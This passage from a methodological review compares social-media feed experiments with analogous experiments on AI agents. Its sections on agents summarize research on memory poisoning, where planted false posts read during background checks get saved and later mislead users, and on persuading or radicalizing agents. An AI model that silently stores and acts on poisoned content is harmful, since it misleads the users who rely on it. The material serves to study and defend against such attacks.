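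With the estimates from X, $b$ is −0.017 and $c$ is 0.141, so in the model the trace accounts for essentially the whole effect. This holds only if both kinds of users respond alike, which is the disputed assumption. The model also works only if the trace can fade or change. Since the algorithmic feed was the default, many people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before. If that earlier use had left a complete and permanent trace, switching the algorithmic feed back on would have added nothing.

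Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting effects of earlier exposure help explain why Meta's chronological feed experiment found no change in attitudes. Users kept their friends, pages and groups, so they may have kept the content that influenced them most. This explains the experiment on like-minded sources less easily, because there Meta reduced the posts from accounts people already followed. If the influence had depended on continuing to see those accounts, it should have weakened. But people can keep an opinion after they stop seeing the content that led to it, and neither experiment would have detected that effect.

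Switching the ranked feed on or off did not change affective polarization on X, so the X results also offer no direct support for a hidden effect on this outcome, one of the main ones in the Meta experiments. The Meta null results are still useful evidence of what would happen if a platform changed its feed for existing users. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if those users had never had a ranked feed. An experiment that switches ranking on for people without it could show more about that.

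### Where an agent can store an effect

Something an AI agent read earlier can also keep influencing it. The agent has no friends list, but the effect can remain in at least four places, and an experimenter has to reset each one differently.

| Where the effect remains | How it influences later behavior | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The earlier text is still part of the model's input | Start a new session |
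| Saved memory | Notes from one session enter the context of later ones | Delete the notes or restore an older copy |
| Chosen subscriptions | The agent keeps reading a source it has added to its list | Restore the original list |
| Trained weights (the model's parameters) | Training changed how the model responds to any input | Use a model trained without the material |

Agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, have all four. The weights belong to the underlying language model, and OpenClaw manages the rest. It keeps long-term notes in one file and a list of background tasks in another, and the agent can edit both. An agent that adds a forum to its list of things to check every morning changes its future exposure, even if its opinion hasn't changed yet, much as a person does by following a new account.

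In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when such an agent reads posts in the background. OpenClaw wakes the agent at intervals to check email, news or forums. By default, these checks run in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent reads enters the context it later uses to answer the user. The user normally sees none of this unless the agent decides to alert them.

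The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, and planted false posts. Some recommended a software version with a known security flaw, some promoted an invented financial product with a hidden weakness, and others cited nonexistent academic papers. None of the posts contained instructions for the agents. Five agents with different personalities, all running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during background checks, and the user then gave them a related task.

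When the task came in the same session, and both a moderator's authority and unanimous comments supported the post, the agents often acted on the false claim, at rates from 17% for an agent with a skeptical personality to 61% for a bold one. This effect carried over through the context and could end with the session.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the agents unrelated tasks, closing the session and asking the question in a new one. Before the session closed, the user either said nothing about memory or asked the agent to save things, in increasingly explicit terms.

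| What the user asked before the session ended | False claim saved | Misled in the new session | Misled with web search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint to jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| A polite request to save what it had learned | 40% | 24% | 11% |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64% | 42% | 22% |
| A request to review the whole session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 42% |

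All the agents had read the false posts, so the differences between the rows come from what they saved. Where nothing entered long-term memory, the posts had no influence once the context was gone. The percentages fit 45 runs per row, one for each combination of five agents and nine false claims, so the true rate in the first row could still be as high as about 7%. In the other rows, if only agents that had saved a claim were misled by it, this happened in about 60% to 80% of the cases where they had saved it.

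The requests to save notes were ordinary, and none mentioned the false posts. Some agent software also saves notes automatically before it shortens a long conversation, which could have the same result without any request. A note may omit its source, so that the agent later treats a stranger's post as its own knowledge. Web search helped, but the agents didn't always use it, and sometimes they still relied on the note after searching.

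Zhang and colleagues also mixed the false posts with harmless ones and let OpenClaw trim the context as usual, and some of the influence still reached later sessions. The exact rates probably won't apply to other systems, because Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, the tests of saved memory used the most persuasive version of the posts, and the software dates from January 2026. A fix proposed in February removes uneventful background checks from the session's record, but the checks still share a session with the user's conversation.

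### Testing on, off and on-then-off

With agents, an experimenter can include the group that was missing on X. The experiment needs two periods and four sets of fresh copies, all made from the same saved state. In each period, an agent reads either the content under study or neutral text of the same length on the same topic. All the agents answer the same question at the end. For example, the content might favor rent control, and the outcome might be the share of agents that recommend it.

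| First period | Second period | Recommend rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 50% |
| Neutral | Favorable | 58% |
| Favorable | Neutral | 56% |
| Favorable | Favorable | 60% |

Switching the favorable content on in the second period raises recommendations by 8 percentage points, from 50% to 58%, but switching it off lowers them by only 4 points, from 60% to 56%. The carry-over is the 6-point difference between agents that read the content only in the first period and agents that never read it (56% versus 50%). An experimenter who tested only removal would report the 4-point drop and miss the carry-over.

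Because the experimenter assigns each agent's history at random, this design also avoids the main weakness of the X experiment, which was that users had chosen their own earlier feeds.

To find where the 6-point carry-over is stored, the experimenter can save each agent that read favorable content when the first period ends and make four copies of it. One copy continues unchanged, another starts a new session, a third also loses its saved notes, and a fourth also gets its original list of sources back. If the shares recommending rent control are 56%, 55%, 51% and 50% respectively, most of the carry-over is in the notes, because deleting them removes 4 of the 6 points. The order of the resets can matter, since a saved note may include an instruction to keep checking a particular forum. Testing all eight combinations of the three resets would show whether it does.

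None of these resets changes the weights. Even a fresh copy of the model was probably trained on arguments about rent control, so agents that read only neutral text are more like people who have just left a ranked feed than people who have never seen one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of additional content on top of that earlier exposure. Experimenters can reduce the earlier exposure by inventing the subject, as Zhang and colleagues did with their financial products. Measuring the influence of training would require two versions of the model, one trained with the relevant documents and one without.

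The second period also has to be long enough to resemble real use. A changed stance can persist through unrelated tasks, so doing them doesn't necessarily reset the agent. To measure how quickly the carry-over fades, the experimenter could ask for a recommendation after one, ten and fifty tasks, using a separate copy of the agent each time. If the same copy were asked each time, its earlier answer would be in its context, and it might repeat that answer to stay consistent long after the original content had stopped affecting it.

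## Changing selected posts instead of the whole algorithm

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many properties of the feed at once, so the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X could measure only the combined effect. A more precise experiment leaves the platform's algorithm running and changes only the posts that researchers suspect of influencing people. For years this required the platform's help, but researchers can now do it with a browser extension, a program that people install in their web browser and that can alter the pages they visit, as an ad blocker does.

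### How a browser extension changes a feed

When someone opens X in a browser, X's server sends posts in batches of about 35. The browser extension intercepts each batch before it reaches the screen and sends the text to the researchers' server, where a language model scores each post for the property under study. The server then reorders, removes or adds posts and returns the altered batch, which the browser displays as if it had come from X. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains these steps for other researchers and describes how an extension can also place survey questions between posts and record which posts a person sees and likes.

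Scoring posts takes time, and if only the treatment group had to wait, the delay would be another difference between the groups. The control group's posts therefore go through the same process but are returned unchanged. In the team's own experiment on X, all participants waited about three seconds for the first posts of a session, and only 24 of 1,256 mentioned the delay afterward.

This method lets researchers test rankings on people's real accounts without a platform's permission, including rankings that no company would offer. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist, told Science Media Centre Spain that the method overcame a challenge that had seemed insurmountable. It also helps with the problem of the comparison condition, because researchers have their own record of what the control group saw, even if X or Facebook changes its algorithm during a study.

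The main limitation is that a browser extension cannot alter mobile apps, where most social media use takes place. The extension also works only with posts that the platform has already selected, which on X are the few dozen that ranked highest in a much larger pool. Researchers can easily move a post down, but to show more posts of some kind, they often have to write them, collect them from chosen accounts or copy them from other participants' feeds. They also can't use the method to change the feeds of a whole social network together. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes open platforms such as Bluesky as an alternative, because outsiders can directly modify the feed algorithms, apps and moderation services there.

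### Hostile political posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the procedure in detail. The researchers targeted posts that express antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, defined by eight attitudes that include dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. GPT-3.5 checked every political post for all eight, and posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

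The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. In the first, which 727 people completed, the treated group saw fewer hostile posts. In the second, which 529 people completed, the treated group saw more. The server took the added posts from those X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days, and the treatment ran for the next seven.

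To reduce exposure, the server moved each hostile post down by ten times the product of its position and score. For example, a post in third place that expressed five of the eight attitudes moved down 150 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so few participants would have reached it. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% compared with the control group, while in the other experiment it rose by 23%.

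The day after the study, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group on a thermometer from 0 to 100 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts rated them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Survey questions inside the feed gave similar results: 3.24 degrees warmer and 2.56 degrees colder. Anger while scrolling fell by about 5 points out of 100 with fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 with more, but the final survey showed no effect on emotions.

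The confidence interval for each of the two main estimates only narrowly excludes zero. But the estimates come from separate groups of people, and both point in the directions the researchers had predicted. Combined, they are about three standard errors from zero, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was comparable to three years of average change in the United States. Nobody measured whether the shift lasted beyond the following day, so this comparison applies only to its size.

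The sample was unusually political. During screening, the extension scrolled through each volunteer's feed, and the researchers admitted only people for whom at least 5% of posts concerned politics or social issues. This excluded 26.5% of those screened. If the treatment would have had no effect on the excluded people, the average effect of reducing hostile posts among everyone screened would be about 1.6 degrees instead of 2.1. The screening made sense for testing whether hostile posts matter, since the treatment requires feeds that contain them, but the result is a poor estimate of the effect on all X users. Participants also received daily reminders to use X.

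The treatment still changed more than hostility. Every hostile post was also political. Before the treatment, hostile posts made up about 10.6% of what participants viewed, and all political posts made up 32%. If other posts from the same feeds replaced the demoted ones, the political share would have fallen to roughly 25%. People may have felt warmer partly because they saw less politics of any kind. Researchers could separate this effect from that of reduced hostility by adding a third group that lost the same number of calm political posts.

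### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used an extension to change feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. They tested five ranking algorithms, three chosen through a competition among researchers and two they chose themselves. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the algorithms or to a control group. The table gives each algorithm's effect on affective polarization, an index of users' experiences (such as learning something useful or seeing something upsetting) and time spent on X. Asterisks mark estimates with P values below 0.05.

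| Ranking | What it did | Polarization, SD | Good experiences, SD | Time on X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
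| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five pooled | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

The pooled reduction in polarization was 0.027 SD (95% interval about 0.003 to 0.051). It includes a fall of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, which is not significant by itself at the 5% level. Roughly half of that fall came from people cooling toward their own party, so their warmth toward the other party probably rose by less than one degree, compared with two degrees in the experiment on hostile posts.

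Stray and colleagues detected no effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, news knowledge, empathy toward the other party, support for partisan violence and beliefs about the other side's support for violence. Even the ranking that added news did not detectably increase news knowledge. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 0.062 SD.

The researchers preregistered ten primary outcomes, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a P value below 0.005. The decline in users' experiences (P of about 0.002) would meet that threshold, but the pooled effect on polarization (P of about 0.02) would not. The evidence that these rankings made social media slightly less pleasant is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made people less polarized.

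The study ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but participants had used their new feeds for only three to four months by the final survey in mid-January. Two rankings began in early September. The others began in early October on X and Reddit and on October 21 on Facebook. The estimate also uses the middle survey, which began only about a week after three of the rankings had started on Facebook.

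### Losing participants

The sample consists of the 9,386 people, out of 17,095 who installed the extension, who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Many of the others removed it almost immediately, perhaps because they were confused about when they would be paid. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

Although the rule drops almost half of the volunteers, it does little damage to the comparison. Everyone had an unaltered feed for at least the first 14 days, so the new rankings cannot have caused anyone to leave in the first week. The results also barely change if the required period is two days (0.027 SD) or two weeks (0.025 SD). The rule does limit the results to people who tolerate a research extension on their computer.

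Dropout after the treatment began is a more serious concern. About 53% of the sample answered at least one later survey. The analysis measures how each person's answers changed, so someone who answered only the first survey does not contribute to the estimated effect on polarization. That estimate is based on roughly 5,000 people instead of 9,386.

Treated and control participants answered later surveys at nearly the same rate (a difference of 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to +3). This is reassuring, but the effect is so small that even a minor imbalance could matter. Suppose the new rankings drove away 2% of the treated respondents, and their polarization would have risen by one SD more than everyone else's. Their absence would make the treated group look 0.02 SD less polarized. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, and Stray and colleagues found no sign that different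 kinds of people left the two groups, but their data can't fully rule it out.

### What a pooled estimate means

Stray and colleagues pooled the five rankings as planned, which gave them a more precise estimate than any single ranking could. The pooled estimate is evidence on a fairly broad question, whether feeds designed by informed researchers reduce polarization on average. It doesn't identify what caused the reduction, because one ranking reordered comments, another inserted news and a third replaced political posts.

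The pooled estimate for time on X is misleading because the five rankings had different effects. Four estimates are positive, but the one for Diverse Approval is clearly negative, so if a company adopted that ranking because "prosocial ranking" increases use, its users would probably spend less time on X. The pooled decline in users' experiences comes mostly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The ranking that demoted toxic posts reduced polarization by nearly as much as Add News, without a detectable decline in users' experiences.

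All five rankings could have the same true effect on polarization, even though only two of the estimates are statistically significant. The largest and smallest estimates differ by 0.033 SD, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.02 by a rough calculation that allows for their shared control group. Testing whether demoting toxic posts adds anything to promoting constructive ones would require many more people in the two groups being compared.

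### Why targeted changes found effects

Meta's experiments with whole feeds found no detectable change in affective polarization, while these two studies did. The results disagree less than this suggests, because Meta's intervals, which ran from about −0.03 to 0.03 SD, include the pooled reduction of 0.027 SD. Stray and colleagues may have found an effect that Meta's experiments were too imprecise to detect.

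The experiment on hostile posts conflicts with Meta's results a little more. If feelings toward people's own party stayed the same, and if the thermometer gap varied as much as in Stray's sample (an SD of 35 points), 2.11 degrees is about 0.06 SD. That is 1.9 standard errors from Meta's estimate of zero. Averaging the sizes of the reduction and the increase raises this to 2.4 standard errors. This is some evidence of a real difference, but not enough to be confident.

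If the difference is real, targeting individual posts is a plausible cause. The chronological feed on Facebook nearly halved the share of uncivil posts, but these made up only about 3% of the feed, so it removed one or two posts in a hundred. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost ten in a hundred, by their broader definition of hostility. The chronological feed also added content from untrustworthy sources, which might have offset its benefit, and Piccardi and colleagues avoided this. Tucker and Allen point out that Piccardi's team intervened on individual posts, while Meta changed features of the platform.

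Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the whole algorithm on or off didn't change affective polarization on X either. Studying X instead of Facebook therefore can't by itself explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect.

Several other explanations are possible. X in summer 2024 had looser moderation than Facebook in 2020, and the campaign was unusually turbulent. In Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, a news release about the study, Tucker and Allen warn that what was true of Twitter four years ago may not hold for X today. There is weak evidence in Stray's data that the platform matters. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before treatment, polarization fell by only 0.015 SD, and the true effect could easily be zero, though this subgroup is too small to show that it differs from the rest.

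Timing could also explain the difference. Piccardi and colleagues asked about feelings one day after a week of treatment, while Meta's main surveys came after weeks or months. A response that fades as people get used to a new feed would appear in the early survey but not in the later ones. Screening for political feeds probably also increased the effect.

A platform that used the same rankings in its mobile app might, however, have a larger effect than Stray's study found, because the browser extension changed only a small part of what many participants saw. Participants averaged about 8.5 recorded minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, while about half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media.

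Researchers could decide between these explanations by randomly assigning people on one platform to an unchanged feed, a chronological feed or a feed with fewer hostile posts. All three groups would use their feeds during the same weeks and answer the same questions on the same days. If only the group with fewer hostile posts became less polarized, differences in platform, year or sample could not explain the result.

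### Intercepting what an agent reads

The extension method carries over easily to AI agents. An experimenter can put a program between the agent and its search tool to score each page in the results, replace some and pass the rest on. If the agent can reach the web only through that program, this avoids the biggest weakness of browser extensions, which is that people can still read an unaltered feed on their phones.

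The scores need checking, though. Stray and colleagues removed a "nuance" classifier from two of their rankings after finding that it mostly responded to comment length. An experimenter who used that classifier to pick more nuanced pages for an agent would mainly be picking longer ones. The experimenter could detect this problem before the experiment starts by comparing the length, topic and source of the pages the classifier selects and rejects.

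### Equal exposure from one source or four

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a coordinated campaign influences agents more than a single account does. If every account publishes one post per round, agents shown a four-account campaign may see four times as many campaign posts as agents shown a single account. A larger shift in their opinions could then come from the number of posts. To match exposure, the experimenter shows both groups the same number of campaign posts, so the conditions differ only in how many accounts wrote them.

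In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran such a test with seven small open models from four families. Each trial placed 12 agents with different personas on a simulated social platform for six rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a short post about a proposed platform policy, such as mandatory labels for AI-generated content, stated its position on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), and voted on other agents' posts.

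The researchers compared four conditions. In the first, agents saw only the topic. In the second, starting in round two, each agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the other agents' likes. In the remaining two, one of the five posts came from a campaign for one side. A single account wrote all the campaign posts in one condition, and four accounts took turns in the other. In both, 12 agents saw one campaign post in each of five rounds, for 60 impressions. The researchers ran every condition with each combination of four topics, four random starting points and seven models, for 448 trials.

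Using four sources had no reliable advantage over using one. In the four models of the main test, agents moved 0.057 points further toward the campaign's side with four sources than with one (interval −0.009 to 0.125). In the three larger models, they moved 0.040 points less with four sources (interval for the difference −0.113 to 0.035). The researchers had also required in advance that any advantage appear in at least two-thirds of the topics, but in the main test it appeared in only two of the four topics.

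The comparison does not show that campaigns are harmless to agents. It holds reach constant, but a real campaign may use several accounts precisely to reach more readers. The difference between one source and four also does not measure how far either campaign moved the agents, since it would be zero if both campaigns were equally effective or if neither had any effect.

Even with equal impressions, the two conditions differed in wording as well as in the number of accounts. The single account wrote one version of its argument per round, which every agent saw. The four accounts wrote separate versions, so different agents saw different wording. This variety could have produced any apparent benefit of having several sources, or hidden a real one. An experimenter could separate the two effects by having one account publish all four versions in one condition and four accounts publish identical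 text in another.

The clearest result was that, in the final round, posts by agents that had seen the ranked feed were more similar in wording than posts by agents that had seen only the topic. On a scale where 0 means no shared words and 1 means the same words in the same proportions, similarity was higher by 0.008 in the main test (0.004 to 0.012) and by 0.011 in the larger models (0.007 to 0.015). The difference was small but appeared for all four topics and six of the seven models. It doesn't mean that the agents came to agree, since two posts can use the same words to argue opposite positions.

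It also doesn't show that ranking made the agents more alike. The agents in the comparison condition saw no posts, so the treatment both showed agents other agents' posts and used likes to select and order them. Agents might copy phrases from any five posts, regardless of how the posts were chosen. Usman and Williamson acknowledge this and recommend adding an unranked feed.

Ranking selects five of the 11 posts that the other agents wrote and then orders them. Four conditions would separate the possible effects. The numbers are invented.

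| What the agent sees | Similarity of final posts |
|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.200 |
| Five random posts in random order | 0.207 |
| The five most-liked posts in random order | 0.210 |
| The five most-liked posts in order of likes | 0.210 |

Here, reading any posts adds 0.007, selecting popular ones adds 0.003 and ordering them adds nothing. The last three conditions show the same number of posts, but popular posts might also be longer or more moderate than random ones. To measure the influence of popularity itself, an experimenter would have to show the same five posts in both conditions and change only the number of likes displayed beside them.

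## Which outcomes count as a changed attitude

When people on X switched the feed algorithm on, their views on policy and current events moved to the right, but their feelings toward the two parties did not change. A researcher measuring only those feelings would have concluded that the algorithm had no effect. The choice of outcome matters even more with AI agents, because an agent's stated opinions and its actions can change independently.

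### What the human studies ask

Feed experiments usually measure feelings toward the parties with a feeling thermometer. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version, in which 0 to 49 is cold, 50 is neutral and 51 to 100 is warm. Affective polarization, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party, can fall because people warm to the other party or cool toward their own, so researchers should report both ratings.

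Policy questions cover what the government should do or which issues matter most. Current-events questions cover people's judgments of recent events, such as the investigations into Trump. Knowledge questions have correct answers, so researchers can tell whether a change is an improvement. Behavior includes voting, donating and following accounts. Platform records of behavior are usually more reliable than people's own reports.

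Views on the news may move more easily than party identity because they rest on less prior information. Suppose an attitude is the average of everything a person has read on a subject, with each item scored from 0 to 100. Ten new items that score 80 raise the average from 50 to 65 if the person had read ten items before, but only to 50.3 if they had read 1,000. Real attitudes aren't simple averages, but research that Seckin and colleagues cite also finds that strong, central attitudes are the most stable. People with no real attitude on a subject often choose an answer more or less arbitrarily. A shift on an unfamiliar topic is therefore easier to produce, but it may be weaker evidence that an attitude has changed.

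Party identity can influence answers about the news too. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed people small declines in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either Democratic President Obama or the Republican Congress. With these answers scored as 100, 50 and 0, people rated identical figures 5 to 10 points lower when the question mentioned the party they opposed. A feed that mentions the parties more often might change such answers in the same way, without changing what anyone knows about the economy.

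### Answering as the researcher wants

Participants may also guess a study's hypothesis and try to please the experimenter by confirming it. For example, someone who believes that a study is meant to show the benefits of a calmer feed may report warmer feelings toward the other party. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the problem in experimental economics, calls the resulting distortion a demand effect and concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

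In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants in total and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the treatment effects. Even paying people to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce a demand effect.

One objection is that participants may not have been paying attention, a view that the blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) attributes to Sood. People who skip the sentence about the study's purpose can't act on it. They may also skip the treatment, in which case survey experiments would avoid demand effects partly because of inattention that also makes them underestimate real treatment effects. The payments are some evidence against this explanation, since they gave people a reason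 to read carefully.

Demand effects are unlikely to explain the main results on X. Participants knew which feed they had to use, but few would have guessed that the researchers expected the algorithm to make them less sympathetic to Zelensky. The purpose is easier to guess when a study changes how much hostility people see and then asks how they feel about their opponents. The browser extension experiments made it harder to guess by altering the feed without telling people how.

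Asking the same question before and after a treatment makes estimates more precise, but it could also make people notice the study's purpose or repeat their first answer. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* notes that the main evidence against such distortion comes from six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey takers. With an agent, researchers can avoid the problem by using separate copies for the before and after measurements.

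### What an experimenter can measure in an agent

An agent's stated stance, the side it takes when asked, is the closest equivalent of a survey answer. With many models, experimenters can also read the probability of each possible answer, which can reveal smaller changes. A fall in the probability of "oppose" from 90% to 60% leaves the most likely answer unchanged, while a fall from 51% to 49% reverses it. Choices and tool calls are closer to behavior than stated answers are. The most detailed record is the trace, the full sequence of searches, pages, edits and other steps in a task.

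Each of these can change for reasons that have little to do with a lasting change in the agent:

| Outcome | Another possible cause of the change | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stated stance | The agent agrees with whoever spoke last, or plays a role it was given | Let a second speaker argue the other side, or remove the role |
| Answer probabilities | The text repeated the words of one answer | Reword the answers |
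| Choice | The agent recognizes a famous experiment and gives the expected result | Use an invented task with the same structure |
| Tool call | The agent copies a search phrase or product name from the text | Express the same argument in other words |
| Trace | Any earlier conversation changes how the agent works | Compare with a neutral conversation and with none |

"Lasting" also needs a definition. If the text is still in the agent's context, getting the same answer again shows only that later material did not displace the text's influence, so a new session is a stricter test. An experimenter can test how general the change is by varying the wording and the speaker, and by giving the agent a task in which the new opinion should matter.

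Agreement across outcomes is good evidence of a changed attitude, but disagreement doesn't show which outcome to trust. For example, Geng and colleagues found that stated beliefs and tool choices often changed by different amounts. If an agent says it favors privacy and then picks the tool that collects more data, its statement predicts what it will say next, and its choice may predict which tool it will pick next. The useful outcome is the one closest to what the agent will do in actual use.

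### Persuasion before an unrelated task

In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether an argument about one subject changes how an agent works on another. They first measured opinions. A model chose between two opposing claims, for instance that universities should keep tenure or that they should reform it. It then read a text, chose again, answered eight unrelated questions and chose a third time.

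A change counted as persisted if the model kept its new answer after the unrelated questions (for example, A, B, B). It counted as faded if the model returned to its first answer (A, B, A). If all three answers were the same (A, A, A), there was no change. The table compares runs without a persuasion tactic to runs in which the text appealed to authority. The percentages are rounded.

| Model | Persuasion tactic | Persisted | Faded | No change |
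|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | None | 52% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Authority | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | None | 33% | 6% | 62% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Authority | 44% | 7% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 87% | 1% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Authority | 75% | 1% | 24% |

GPT-4.1 nano changed sides in 80% of the runs without any tactic. The appeal to authority added about 18 percentage points, so the 69% in the second row greatly overstates its effect. For Llama, all five tactics *reduced* the share of persisting changes, by 6 to 21 points. A model that changes sides this often without any tactic may not have had a settled position to begin with.

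In the second part, GPT-4.1 nano worked on five programming problems and five web research topics. Before the task, it had either no conversation, a neutral one or a persuasive one about an unrelated subject such as the colonization of Mars. After either conversation, the researchers asked the agent to commit to a stance by saying whether it agreed, restating the stance in its own words and naming a consideration it would apply if the topic came up again.

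The commitment step makes it harder to interpret a stance that persists. When the researchers later asked for the agent's position, its context contained both the argument and its own earlier statement of that position, so it may have stayed consistent with what it had written. Leaving out the commitment in a random half of the runs would show how much it contributes to the stance's persistence.

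| Average per run | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: time | 83 s | 61 s | 96 s |
| Web research: searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Web research: different pages | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Web research: different websites | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Programming: time | 21 s | 51 s | 25 s |

Jeong and colleagues report that agents spent 56% more time on research and visited 16% more websites after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. Compared with agents that had no conversation, those in the persuasive conversation took 15% longer and visited 2% fewer websites. In programming tasks, the neutral conversation more than doubled the time, while agents that had read a persuasive argument worked almost as fast as those that had read nothing.

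The differences between the two conversations are too large to be chance, so what an agent reads can affect how it does an unrelated task. But the results don't show that a changed opinion caused this. Web activity rose by a similar amount whether or not the agent had adopted the new stance. Stating a belief directly before the task had the opposite effect. Agents told that they held the belief made 3.2 searches on average, against 4.4 for agents told that they rejected it. Something else in the persuasive texts, such as their tone or level of detail, may have made the agents search more.

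Stated susceptibility did not predict the change in behavior. The researchers gave the agent several one-sentence personas and calculated, for each persona and tactic, how often a new stance persisted and how much the agent's work changed. No relationship between the two measures was statistically significant (P values from 0.083 to 0.854).

This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. All the personas ran on one small model, and the traces varied so much that the standard deviation was often larger than the average. The measure of susceptibility also included the many times personas changed sides without any persuasion, and such noise tends to hide a real relationship. A better test would subtract those changes and compare different models.

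### Repeated claims

People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Repetition can also make people like something more or consider it more important, a broader response called the mere exposure effect. An experimenter who asks only about truth can't tell the two effects apart.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, asked about both. They told four small models to act as social media users and showed them five feeds of four posts each. One claim appeared in every feed, and the model could comment on each post, reshare it or ignore it. In the same context, the model then rated the repeated claim and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. Sentiment is the closest of these to liking. They used 100 claims and collected 336,000 ratings.

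| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated claims than new ones. Gemma's and Qwen's truth ratings rose by about the same amount. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more, which suggests a general preference for familiar claims, while Gemma's ratings rose most for truth. Llama rated repeated claims as slightly truer but less important, interesting and positive. GPT-5 nano's truth ratings did not detectably change, and it rated repeated claims as less interesting.

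The effect also depended on how plausible a claim was to begin with. For Gemma at its higher randomness setting, the fitted relationship between the rating $r$ of a new claim and the rating $r'$ of the same claim after repetition is roughly

$$r' = r + 0.87 - 0.37\,(r-4)$$

A claim that Gemma would have rated 2 therefore rises to about 3.6, while one it would have rated 6 rises only to about 6.1. An experiment that used only plausible claims would have missed most of the effect.

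The design compares five appearances of a claim with none, so it doesn't show whether five have more effect than one. The researchers could have tested this by asking the model to rate the other posts in the feeds, which it had seen once. The model may also have commented on the repeated claim or reshared it, then given a rating consistent with that reaction.

The number of ratings also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Three identical repetitions produced almost the same answers, and the other posts in the feed explained as much of the variation in ratings as the claims did (about a quarter each). Bouleimen and colleagues reasonably warn against assuming that all models respond to repetition as people do. The result for GPT-5 nano is also a poor guide to other kinds of influence, since Geng and colleagues found large shifts in GPT-5's stated beliefs after debate.

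### Personas that become more extreme

Seckin and colleagues had one copy of Llama 3.1 8B try to make another more extreme. The target played one of 3,309 characters, each based on a respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, an American survey of social attitudes. The other copy, the influencer, first found a belief that mattered to the character. It then either reinforced that belief or promoted one the character cared little about, such as the belief that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. In the control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally.

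Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, and how much money and time it would give. They also asked whether it would join a protest that might turn violent or go to war for the belief. They left these questions and answers out of the conversation history so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, which is impossible to do with human participants.

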